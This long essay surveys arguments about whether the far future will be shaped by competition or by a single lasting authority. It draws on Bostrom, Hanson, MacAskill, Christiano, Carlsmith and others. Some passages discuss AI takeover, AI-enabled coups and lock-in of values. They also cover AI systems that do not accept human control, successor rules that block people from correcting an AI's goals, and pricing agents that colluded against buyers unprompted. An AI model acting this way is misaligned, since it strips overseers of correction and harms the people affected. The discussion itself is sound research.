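Private information is hard to share safely. The United States might like to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, but revealing where they are would make them easier to destroy. Cryptography might help, since a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader intended to stand firm. But technology might equally make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it would be a mistake to be very confident either way.

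Rivals may also struggle to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they settle by giving it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later. To prevent this, each country could deposit a large sum with a neutral party, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. More speculatively, they could build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce the agreement automatically.

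Rivals would have to trust machines of this kind, and the 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard that could be. It asked entrants to write software that appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly approved fakes. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

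Greater wealth might make agreement easier because fighting becomes less worthwhile. For example, two rivals might have $1,000 each. Either can attack, with a 60% chance of taking everything the other has and a 40% chance of ending up with $500. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, attacking is worthwhile, because it is more likely to double the attacker's wealth than to halve it. If the rivals had $1 million each and a loser still ended up with $500, winning would still double the attacker's wealth, but losing would halve it about eleven times, so attacking would be a very bad bet.

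An agent that valued each extra dollar as much as the last would attack in both cases. Assadi notes that people care less about extra money as they get richer because of their present psychology, which may not last. Competition might well favour agents that never feel they have enough, and getting richer would not make such agents more peaceful.

People's political and moral goals might also converge. Many policy disputes depend on facts, such as how a tax affects employment, and better evidence could settle some of them. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discover physical laws. Even if there are none, careful reflection might lead everyone to similar values. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi doubts that this will happen. Agreement would also have to come early enough, because competition may change what the most powerful agents want, and they might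 then agree to let it continue.

### When defence is cheap

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may have had one for thousands of years. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most of the good land on the continents but could not reach remote islands. Distance protected the islanders' way of life, however few of them there were, until sailors learned to cross oceans. A community that relies on a defensive advantage is therefore safe only as long as no new invention cancels it.

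Future weapons might have a similar effect. Assadi imagines a world in which every state has a bomb that could destroy the planet. No state would dare invade another, so each could live as it liked, at least until someone set off a bomb by accident or in anger.

Assadi takes no strong view on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. Defenders might see an attacker coming from a great distance and have time to prepare. But a fairly small object moving very fast could devastate a planet, and it could come from any direction. The victims might not know whom to retaliate against, which would benefit whoever struck first.

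The expansion of the universe should eventually favour defence on the largest scale. In tens of billions of years, it will put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, making each group safe from the others. But by then, competition would have had billions of years to determine who lived there.

Safety from attack would not end competition. In a peaceful race for unclaimed stars, the settlers keenest to claim them would still get most of them, though more altruistic settlers might race just as hard and turn to better purposes once they were safe. People inside a secure territory can also compete, so each territory would still need a government or some other way to coordinate.

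### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Assadi gives no estimates, so the numbers below are only illustrations. The last column allows for a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI systems seize power before competition can shape the future.

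| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound | After a 20% chance of extinction or AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Assadi aims to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss an evolutionary future. Someone with moderate views (top row) gets a 15% chance of an evolutionary future, or 12% after the adjustment. To get below 1% (bottom row), someone would have to be 80% confident at every step that the condition will hold.

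The word "given" in the formula matters. If rival powers never form a world government, it may be because they distrust or cannot monitor one another, which would also make looser agreements harder. Anyone who estimates the chance of coordination without accounting for this will probably set the bound too low.

The true probability of an evolutionary future could also be far above the bound, because each condition makes it possible to avoid that future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In the top row, there is an 85% chance that at least one condition holds. If competition still prevailed in 30% of those cases, the total probability would rise from 15% to about 40%.

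The allowance for AI takeover is rough. A single AI system that seized power would be a singleton, even though humanity would not have chosen it. But if several AI systems seized power together, they might keep competing, which would be much closer to an evolutionary future than to an escape from one.

### Must competition win if all three are missing?

The bound depends on the premise that competition will certainly prevail if all three conditions are missing. Assadi accepts this in the interview and sees no other way to avoid competition. The premise is open to some doubt, although most of the apparent exceptions turn out to involve some kind of coordination.

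The conditions can be met to different degrees. A loose agreement might shrink a competitive advantage without eliminating it. A smaller advantage takes longer to prevail, and better institutions or defences might appear in the meantime. Continual changes in technology could also keep reversing the advantage so that it never adds up. But this seems more likely to delay the outcome than prevent it, because if the laws of nature are fixed, there is probably a best way to do most tasks, and progress should slow down as people approach it.

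Competition might also end well if selection favours cooperation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) accepts that this can happen, but only if agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, can punish cheats, and have enough time for selection to work before too much damage accumulates. It argues that AI systems in use today often don't meet these conditions. Some AI pricing agents have learned without instruction to keep prices above the competitive level, a form of cooperation that benefits sellers at buyers' expense.

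*Interactive Alignment* (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep caring for humans while selection acts on what the agents want. It models an economy in which each agent has a "constitution" governing how it trades and expands, and looks for populations that selection would leave unchanged. Human groups can sustain altruism if some members are willing to punish selfishness even when doing so leaves them worse off, and suitable constitutions might protect care for humans in a similar way. A stable population of agents that care for humans would show that competition need not destroy such care. But someone would have to design and establish it, and agents that enforced the same principles on one another would have something very similar to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

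Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object more broadly that writers on the far future underestimate how well markets and democracy correct mistakes. They compare these writers to Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and concentrated ownership, but failed to foresee how societies would respond. New industries created work that no one had imagined, and democratic governments built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib imagine a far future in which markets and democracy have spread over many planets, with several levels of federation and looser rules at the levels that cover more territory.

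If they are right, a civilisation could do well without anyone choosing its destination in advance. But their vision still depends on coordination. The American government could break up Standard Oil because it had authority over the company, and no comparable body has authority over states. In the federation they imagine, large regions have agreed to basic rules for peaceful relations, and that agreement would itself be strong multilateral coordination. They also concede that AI voters who could easily be copied might break democracy unless its institutions changed.

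The premise is therefore plausible but not certain. If it has an 80% chance of being true, the 12% in the table's top row falls to just under 10%.

### Forecasts of a singleton

Bostrom's view that a singleton is more likely than not rests mainly on a historical trend. Political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and countries have more recently formed regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom adds that surveillance, better communications and artificial intelligence could make a singleton easier to create, while encryption could make central control harder. A catastrophe might speed up political integration, since governments founded both the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars. His forecast has no deadline and covers every kind of singleton, so it is much more likely to come true than a prediction of a world state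 this century.

Assadi traces the trend further back, to single cells that evolved into larger organisms and animals that formed societies, but notes as counterevidence that no state has ever ruled the world. The strength of this counterevidence depends on when we start counting. A rule from the mathematician Laplace starts by treating every possible yearly chance of an event as equally likely, then adjusts for the years in which the event didn't happen. If we count about 5,000 years of states without a world state, the rule gives a chance of about 4% that one will form in the next 200 years. If we count only from 1945, on the grounds that nobody could have governed the whole planet much earlier, it gives about 71%. Neither figure is very reliable, and they differ so much that the absence of a world state so far is weak evidence about whether one will form.

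The trend toward larger states may stop short of a world state. Large states often formed when one state conquered smaller ones or when smaller ones united against a common enemy. A world state would have no outsiders to unite against, and nuclear weapons have made conquering the last few rivals far more dangerous.

Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that the world is likely to develop global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with recognised authority and make cooperation much easier. They find support in three schools of thought about international relations:

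- Realists think that states care above all about security. After 1945 some of them concluded that nuclear weapons would lead to either a world empire or the destruction of civilisation. Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, prefers shared control over the most dangerous weapons, with several separate authorities having to agree before anyone could use them.
- Constructivists think that ideas such as honour and recognition also shape what states do. Alexander Wendt uses this to argue that a world state is inevitable.
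- Liberals emphasise trade, international institutions and democracy. Trade makes war more expensive, institutions make agreements easier to reach and monitor, and democracies seldom fight one another. The result would be a union of states that resembled the European Union more than an empire.

Jebari and Adler expect such a system within a few centuries if it comes at all. They point to the growth of international law and to world trade, which rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

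Each of the three rival schools also contains people who disagree, which weakens the support they provide. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans less of a barrier. They leave his argument about institutions to others, although their liberal route depends on whether he is right.

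Peace alone would also not prevent an evolutionary future. Members of the European Union do not fight one another, but they still compete for investment. Deudney's shared control over weapons would not stop firms or digital minds from competing in other ways. A world system of governance would need the power to forbid profitable practices, which is much greater than the power to settle disputes.

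Recent politics gives little reason to hope that the competition will be stopped. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reported that leading scholars were again taking world government seriously, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a world in which geopolitical rivalry and fragmented institutions make it hard to agree on a single approach to governing AI. Bostrom warns against judging the distant future by passing trends in international affairs, and that applies to encouraging trends as well as discouraging ones.

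Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, makes the boldest forecast. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights of their own, and will sometimes risk their security for this. Unequal recognition is unstable because those denied equality keep struggling for it, and those on top find respect from people they look down on not very satisfying. States that recognise one another fight more limited wars and eventually cooperate against aggressors. But any state can still abandon such an arrangement, so recognition becomes a secure right only when a world state can enforce it. Wendt allows for setbacks and guesses that the process will take up to about 200 years.

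The argument gives a reason why people might keep pressing for a world state, but it does not show that they must succeed. Groups that want recognition often seek independence, and many would see a world state as a threat to the identity they want others to respect. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little apart from death is beyond human choice, so a constructivist should be the last person to call a political outcome inevitable. Wendt (2015) still held that a world state was inevitable in a lecture more than ten years after he first published the view.

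Hanson expects design to have much less influence. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* he observes that plans have changed the details of history, but competition between species, cultures, empires and firms best explains its overall course. He suspects that people now trust planning because wealth has revived the attitudes of foragers, who made important decisions by consensus. Even if correct, this explanation is not evidence that plans will fail.

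His stronger argument is that complex structures such as firms, legal systems and software tend to decay with age, and he expects the same of any government powerful enough to manage competition across the world. For similar reasons, he doubts that a single AI could stay free of internal conflict and rule forever. But his examples are institutions run by people who grow old and die, and software that people keep modifying, so they may be a poor guide to an AI that could restore itself to an earlier state.

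Hanson also thinks a world government would probably forbid travel to other stars, because distant colonies could escape its control. If he is right about both the ban and the decay, the government's decline would eventually cause civilisation to decline too, and there would be no colonies elsewhere to carry on.

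## Whether a single authority would keep its founders' values

Hanson doubts that any world government could last, which matters even to someone who is sure that a singleton will form. A humane society can shape the far future through a singleton only if the founders inherit its humane values and the singleton then keeps them. A cruel clique can seize power in a decent society, or a decent constitution can decay. Most of the discussion is about decay, because artificial intelligence might remove nearly everything that has made rulers' values change in the past.

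Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that values could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will build such institutions.

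### What counts as lock-in

*What is lock-in?* records a simple definition that Riedel had proposed earlier, in which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. The paper itself uses a broader definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction qualifies, and so might one of two rival powers gaining lasting supremacy, even if the winner's laws go on changing for centuries.

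A regime can be permanent even if someone has the power to change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never wants to. This is a reason to define lock-in broadly, so that it covers regimes that nobody will change as well as those that nobody can. The broader definition, as its authors admit, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

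### Why rulers' values have changed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go through the main reasons why states have not kept their values, and each has a possible remedy.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A singleton has no foreign rivals |
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the direction of Soviet and Chinese communism | Rulers who do not age, or AI systems in their place |
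| Rebellion | Coups succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside | Loyal AI soldiers and police |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | An end to major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Imperfect transmission | Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about modern moral problems | Stored minds that can answer new questions |

Removing just one cause of change may not make a regime last much longer. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four more years, presumably because most lose power for other reasons. If four independent causes each have a 2% chance of ending a regime in any year, it will last about 13 years on average, and removing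 one cause raises this to only about 17. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to cut its total risk to about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Lock-in therefore requires defending against every cause at once, including any that nobody has thought of.

Some institutions have lasted surprisingly well without advanced technology. Assadi mentions certain constitutions and many features of the world religions, and quotes John Adams's 1787 prediction that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill thinks the American founders might still influence the very distant future if the United States wins a race to superintelligence and builds AI-run institutions on liberal principles.

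### How AI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could try to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings in disputes. It would keep copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. This would be similar to American judges being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

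Storing the values accurately is the easiest part of preserving them. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the authority would have to keep copies far apart and replace any it lost.

Loyalty is more difficult, since human supporters always have other desires, such as safety and status. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could fall out as each pursued its own happiness. They expect AI systems designed for the purpose to be more reliable.

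Rulers might also design their subjects. MacAskill thinks the people in a future dictatorship would probably approve of it sincerely because someone would have designed them to, so it would need no secret police. A free society could do something similar without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end it.

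If the population included people whom nobody had designed, the authority could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person. The price of computation has fallen at least sixfold each decade, and two more decades at that rate would cut the cost to about $2,400 a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that much lighter surveillance would be enough. The authority would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own.

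Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. If they could hold power for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long it works depends on whether the risk of losing power keeps falling. With a constant 5% risk at each stage, the rulers would have a 42% chance of getting through 17 stages, or 1.3 million years, but they would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 5% and halved at each stage, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing it.

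Some leaders might want to make their values permanent, since rulers have often gone to great lengths to make their beliefs prevail. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. AI might give even unambitious leaders a reason to seek stability. If it made wars and political upheavals happen many times faster, they might need strong controls just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once those controls were in place, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

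### Drift and selection inside a singleton

This all assumes that people can give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a dominant power could forbid rival systems and test its own for as long as it liked. They expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge if people fail even at this.

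An AI that began with the right values might not keep them. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and if its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them. To guard against this, the authority could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers. A majority vote would cancel out random changes but would not help if the same discovery changed every copy in the same way. An authority determined to prevent that could ban the troublesome idea, or stop progress in philosophy and technology altogether. A civilisation that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

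It will also sometimes be unclear what counts as drift. Suppose the founders tell a singleton to preserve democracy, and citizens later become able to make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. Someone has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. A fresh copy of the original AI would give an answer, but the founders never considered the question and might have disagreed about it.

Mistakes can also accumulate as AI systems design their replacements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a rule under which an AI helps to build a successor only if the successor will follow the same rule. It warns that controlling many generations of AI would presumably be even harder than controlling one, which is already hard. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving the founders' values, those values would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. The rule would also suppress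 people's ability to change an AI's goals, so founders who made an error in the first system could not correct it in the next. Many researchers consider this ability an important protection against accidents.

Departments, AI systems and groups of citizens could also keep competing for budgets and influence within a singleton, and an authority that made more copies of its best performers would be selecting among its own parts. Those who spend time checking that their successors share their values might lose ground to those who don't. If the authority suppressed all internal competition instead, it might stagnate and become easier to overthrow.

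Frequent resets could keep this kind of selection under control. Suppose one AI system in a million acquires a trait that makes it spread 1% faster than the others in each round of copying. After about 1,400 rounds, half of all systems will have the trait. If the authority restores every system to its original state after each 100 rounds, the trait's share will less than triple before a reset removes it. But this works only if the systems that carry out the resets don't change either, and if the authority stays careful even after ten thousand years without trouble.

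Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met powerful aliens. The argument that stability is feasible seems strong, at least for an authority willing to make large sacrifices, but it is much harder to judge whether a real government would keep making them.

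If a singleton ruled for a million years, most of Earth's habitable future would still lie ahead, and the founders' values could disappear if competition then resumed. Those values would be more likely to survive if the singleton had already settled space and star systems were easy to defend, because the first owners could then keep their systems indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output.

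Lock-in is also more likely over longer periods. If civilisation had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it would almost certainly enter one within 10,000 years. But by then competition might have changed what people value. MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects, but he expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be.

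### Whose values the founders would bring

A single authority founded by consent would probably preserve the most of a society's humaneness, because many governments would have to accept the terms and each could refuse those its people found intolerable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the design of such institutions would be enormously important, since a world constitution would face no competition from other states and so could last for an extremely long time.

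An authority founded by consent would also inherit its society's moral blind spots. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong with them. The American constitutional convention of 1787 left slavery in place. Negotiators bargain for those they represent, so animals, digital minds and anyone else without representation would depend on the negotiators' sympathy. A society's concern for outsiders would therefore matter more than how well its members treat one another.

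If a single authority arises by conquest, the humaneness of the winning country matters far more than that of the losers. MacAskill suggests that how good the long-run future is could depend on whether the United States or China becomes dominant. But a country that is gentle at home can still be brutal to the people it defeats. Much would also depend on how far the winner's citizens controlled the leaders who wrote the new rules.

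A coup would carry over much less. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. Obedient AI systems could remove this check. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that studies risks from AI, warns that leaders already in office could seize power gradually, using AI surveillance and policing to subdue opponents. *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before, because rulers would no longer need their people.

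The takeover might not look like one. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a possible version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, Americans keep voting and are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

People who seize power are unlikely to be typical of their society. MacAskill expects would-be world dictators to be more narcissistic, Machiavellian, psychopathic and sadistic than most people. If 1% of people were dangerously cruel, and each of them were 20 times as likely as anyone else to lead a successful coup, they would lead about 17% of successful coups.

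However, secure power might make some rulers behave better. Much past cruelty served a purpose. Leopold II's regime in the Congo brutalised people to make them collect rubber, and many kings killed rivals who would otherwise have killed them. A ruler with machine labour and no possible challenger would have neither motive, and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing. This is a good reason to expect less cruelty from an ordinary selfish ruler, but it does not apply to someone who enjoys cruelty or wants revenge. Where a coup is possible, a society's humaneness probably matters most because it shapes the institutions that might prevent one, and less because it shapes the upbringing of whoever wins.

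An AI whose goals its makers did not intend would still get its values partly from human writing and from the behaviour its trainers rewarded. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers can watch an AI far more closely than anyone watches a person, and can try to reward only good behaviour.

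An AI that has seized power has clearly not turned out as its makers hoped, but Davidson argues that training might fail to make an AI accept human control and still make it care about people. This is less reassuring for AI systems that learn mainly from tasks a computer can mark automatically, such as programming. Such training could instil a drive to use resources efficiently and skip everything the task does not require, and an AI with that drive might use much of the future for things people see no value in. Davidson's comparison is a rough research note that relies partly on how pleasant the chatbots of early 2025 were, and good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what an AI would do once nobody could stop it. How much humaneness the AI inherited would depend more on a few developers' training methods than on the public's morals.

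### Fixing values or leaving room to change them

The founders could make their initial opinions permanent, or only a process for revising them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, its AI guards could prevent a coup but still let voters replace the government.

MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future without having decided in advance what that future is. Summarising MacAskill's ideas, the interviewer Robert Wiblin offers the US Constitutional Convention as a model for locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than a particular outcome.

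If everyone who thinks carefully for long enough reaches similar values, the founders need only be decent enough to let the thinking continue, and most other features of their society will stop mattering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that this might happen, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values. But if people's conclusions depend on where they start, or on which arguments they hear first, the founders' society will affect the values people end up with, however long they reflect. Davidson observes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, so views can change a great deal, but this doesn't show whether they would all change in the same direction.

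Even a dictator might reconsider his values. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a lasting change is not necessarily bad, since people who lived forever might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. MacAskill is less hopeful about dictators, because moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views in open debate, and a dictator need never listen to a critic. People may also become able to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could then choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and would not want to reverse the choice.

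A process that allows change can also allow change for the worse. Voters might give power to a tyrant who then abolishes voting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that some permanent rules may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that the technology for making good principles permanent could also make malicious ones permanent. Even well-meaning founders would have to choose the few permanent rules using only the moral understanding of their own time.

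## Whether humane values can survive under competition

If no singleton forms, nobody can enforce humane values, and the agents who hold them have to compete with everything else that is growing. Selection acts on what agents do, so their motives affect who survives only if they lead to different behaviour. Kindness is a disadvantage when it uses resources that a rival would spend on growth, but an altruist who plans far enough ahead might behave almost exactly like a selfish rival.

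### Why selection need not favour selfishness

Tomasik quotes a 2013 version of this argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano argues that whatever people want for the far future, they have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves. For example, an altruist may want to fill the universe with happy people while a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the rival is expanding, the altruist will expand too, or join with others to stop him, before starting to make people happy.

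History seems to contradict this, since ruthless agents have often beaten compassionate ones. Christiano attributes this to the fact that hardly any of them were planning for the long run. Animals follow drives rather than working backwards from a distant goal. An animal driven to help others spends resources now, while one driven to win territory gains them. Humans plan better but cannot reliably pass on their plans. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation that lasts for centuries has to keep hiring, so its aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. These obstacles would shrink if future agents could decide exactly what their successors will want.

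Selection might then favour patience. Suppose two investors start with the same sum and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of the fund each year and the other spends 1%. After 200 years the patient investor is about 470 times as rich. Christiano concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then.

Tomasik accepts that some pure altruism could survive in this way, but expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and armies also plan strategically, and an egoist who hopes to live for a billion years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. It is also unclear what altruists would gain by thinking a million years ahead instead of a few decades. Rich egoists will invest in advanced AI and try to influence its values whether or not they care about the distant future. His rough guess is that the future balance between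 egoism and altruism will look like the balance among powerful people today, many of whom are mildly altruistic but mostly serve themselves.

Much of today's altruism might disappear even if strategic altruists survive. People often help because they feel pity, and Tomasik thinks selection could eliminate such feelings. Only the altruism of those who had planned for it would then remain.

### Saving first and giving later

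If an altruist and a rival each start with half of all resources, earn the same return and reinvest everything, they keep equal shares indefinitely. If the altruist instead gives away 1% of its holdings each year, the ratio of its wealth to the rival's falls by 1% a year.

| Years | Altruist's share if it reinvests everything | Altruist's share if it gives away 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
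| 50 | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 27% |
| 200 | 50% | 12% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% |

If the return were 5% and growth somehow lasted 500 years, the patient altruist would end up with about 120 times the total that the early giver had given away and kept. But the patient altruist would have helped nobody during those 500 years. A society that behaved like its most selfish rival for five centuries would not be humane by any ordinary standard, whatever it intended to do later.

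A comment on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between two uses of the word "values". People use it both for the strategies by which something survives and spreads, such as instincts and traditions, and for goals that may have nothing to do with survival. An agent can postpone a goal without abandoning it, but a tradition of kindness that nobody practises for centuries will probably die out. Humaneness consists of norms and institutions, so it is largely a tradition. The argument for patience therefore gives much more reason to expect altruistic goals to survive than humane societies.

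Waiting is easier to defend when the race has a definite end. Tomasik notes that Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made a similar argument about settling space. Two civilisations might start ten light years apart, one wanting to fill its star systems with people leading happy lives and the other wanting only to spread. The first could send probes just as fast by waiting to create people until it had reached the most distant galaxies it could. Its probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these would add very little to the data they need anyway. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

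How much a slower civilisation loses to its rival depends heavily on the size of its handicap. Suppose the two start ten light years apart, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and the universe is not expanding. A civilisation that is slower by a fraction *e* then keeps a sphere about 10/*e* light years across, because it can get that far before its rival catches up. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, the sphere is ten trillion light years across. In reality, the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so the slower civilisation loses practically nothing. With a handicap of 1%, the sphere is only 1,000 light years across, a small part of one galaxy.

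Digital probes could keep their instructions intact by comparing copies. But sending altruistic probes would still require owners who can defend the star systems the probes reach, and someone willing to fund them when selfish probes might be simpler to build.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) later named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which considers AI systems that do not share human goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is anything, such as money, that can later be used for almost any purpose. Applied more broadly, the assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage.

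The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the strategy cannot exist. The proof works because the players are identical except in who moves first. Real competitors differ in many other ways, and each difference might give one of them an advantage that the others cannot copy.

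In comments on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the assumption that copying would succeed by default. Dai argued that if people compete through AI assistants that respect their wishes, the assistants will also respect their mistakes, which rival AI systems could exploit. People also may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the assistants would follow broad wishes, such as making money while keeping the user in control, and could use their own judgement about how to do so. He accepted that users might be unable to tell whether they were still in control, so the assistants would have to act on what users would want after careful reflection. His reply therefore depends on AI that can reliably work out what that is.

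Human impatience is another problem. Suppose humans and AI systems with other goals start with equal resources, but humans spend 90% of theirs within their own lifetimes while the AI systems save everything. Humans would then hold about 9% of the resources left for the long run. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, after which the two sides can compete on equal terms. Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

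Another comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, points out that some goals make influence easier to gain. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for a goal whose results are easy to check, and people are easier to unite around a simple goal. For example, counting the goods a factory makes is much easier than finding out whether its workers' lives are going well. Threats also undermine the assumption, because its original justification supposed that one side's loss is always the other's gain. A threat to hurt people can be used to blackmail somebody who cares about them, but not a rival who doesn't care about anybody.

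### Races nobody wants and rivals who enjoy the race

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether good values would be at a disadvantage even if AI reliably did what people wanted. He expects machines to do almost every job better than humans eventually, but does not think this means human values must lose out. AI systems could do all the work and still serve those values, just as a hired guard protects children because their parent wants them safe.

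He thinks people often confuse two kinds of competition. One is an arms race, which both sides would prefer to stop. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 and spend 30 of it on weapons, but are no safer than if each had spent 5. A treaty limiting both to 5 would leave each with 25 more to spend on other things, so both have a reason to want it, though they may not trust each other enough to sign.

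No treaty of this kind can satisfy a rival who wants the race for its own sake. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that values growth and consuming resources as ends in themselves. He called such agents "locusts" in the talk but came to regret the label because it made them sound like pests, and suggested "power maximiser" instead.

An AI that wants only to make paperclips needs matter to turn into them, so it would gladly agree with an altruist that neither will burn up galaxies just to travel faster. A power maximiser, by contrast, might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and wouldn't consider that wasteful. It might agree to avoid a war that would slow it down, but not to leave resources unused.

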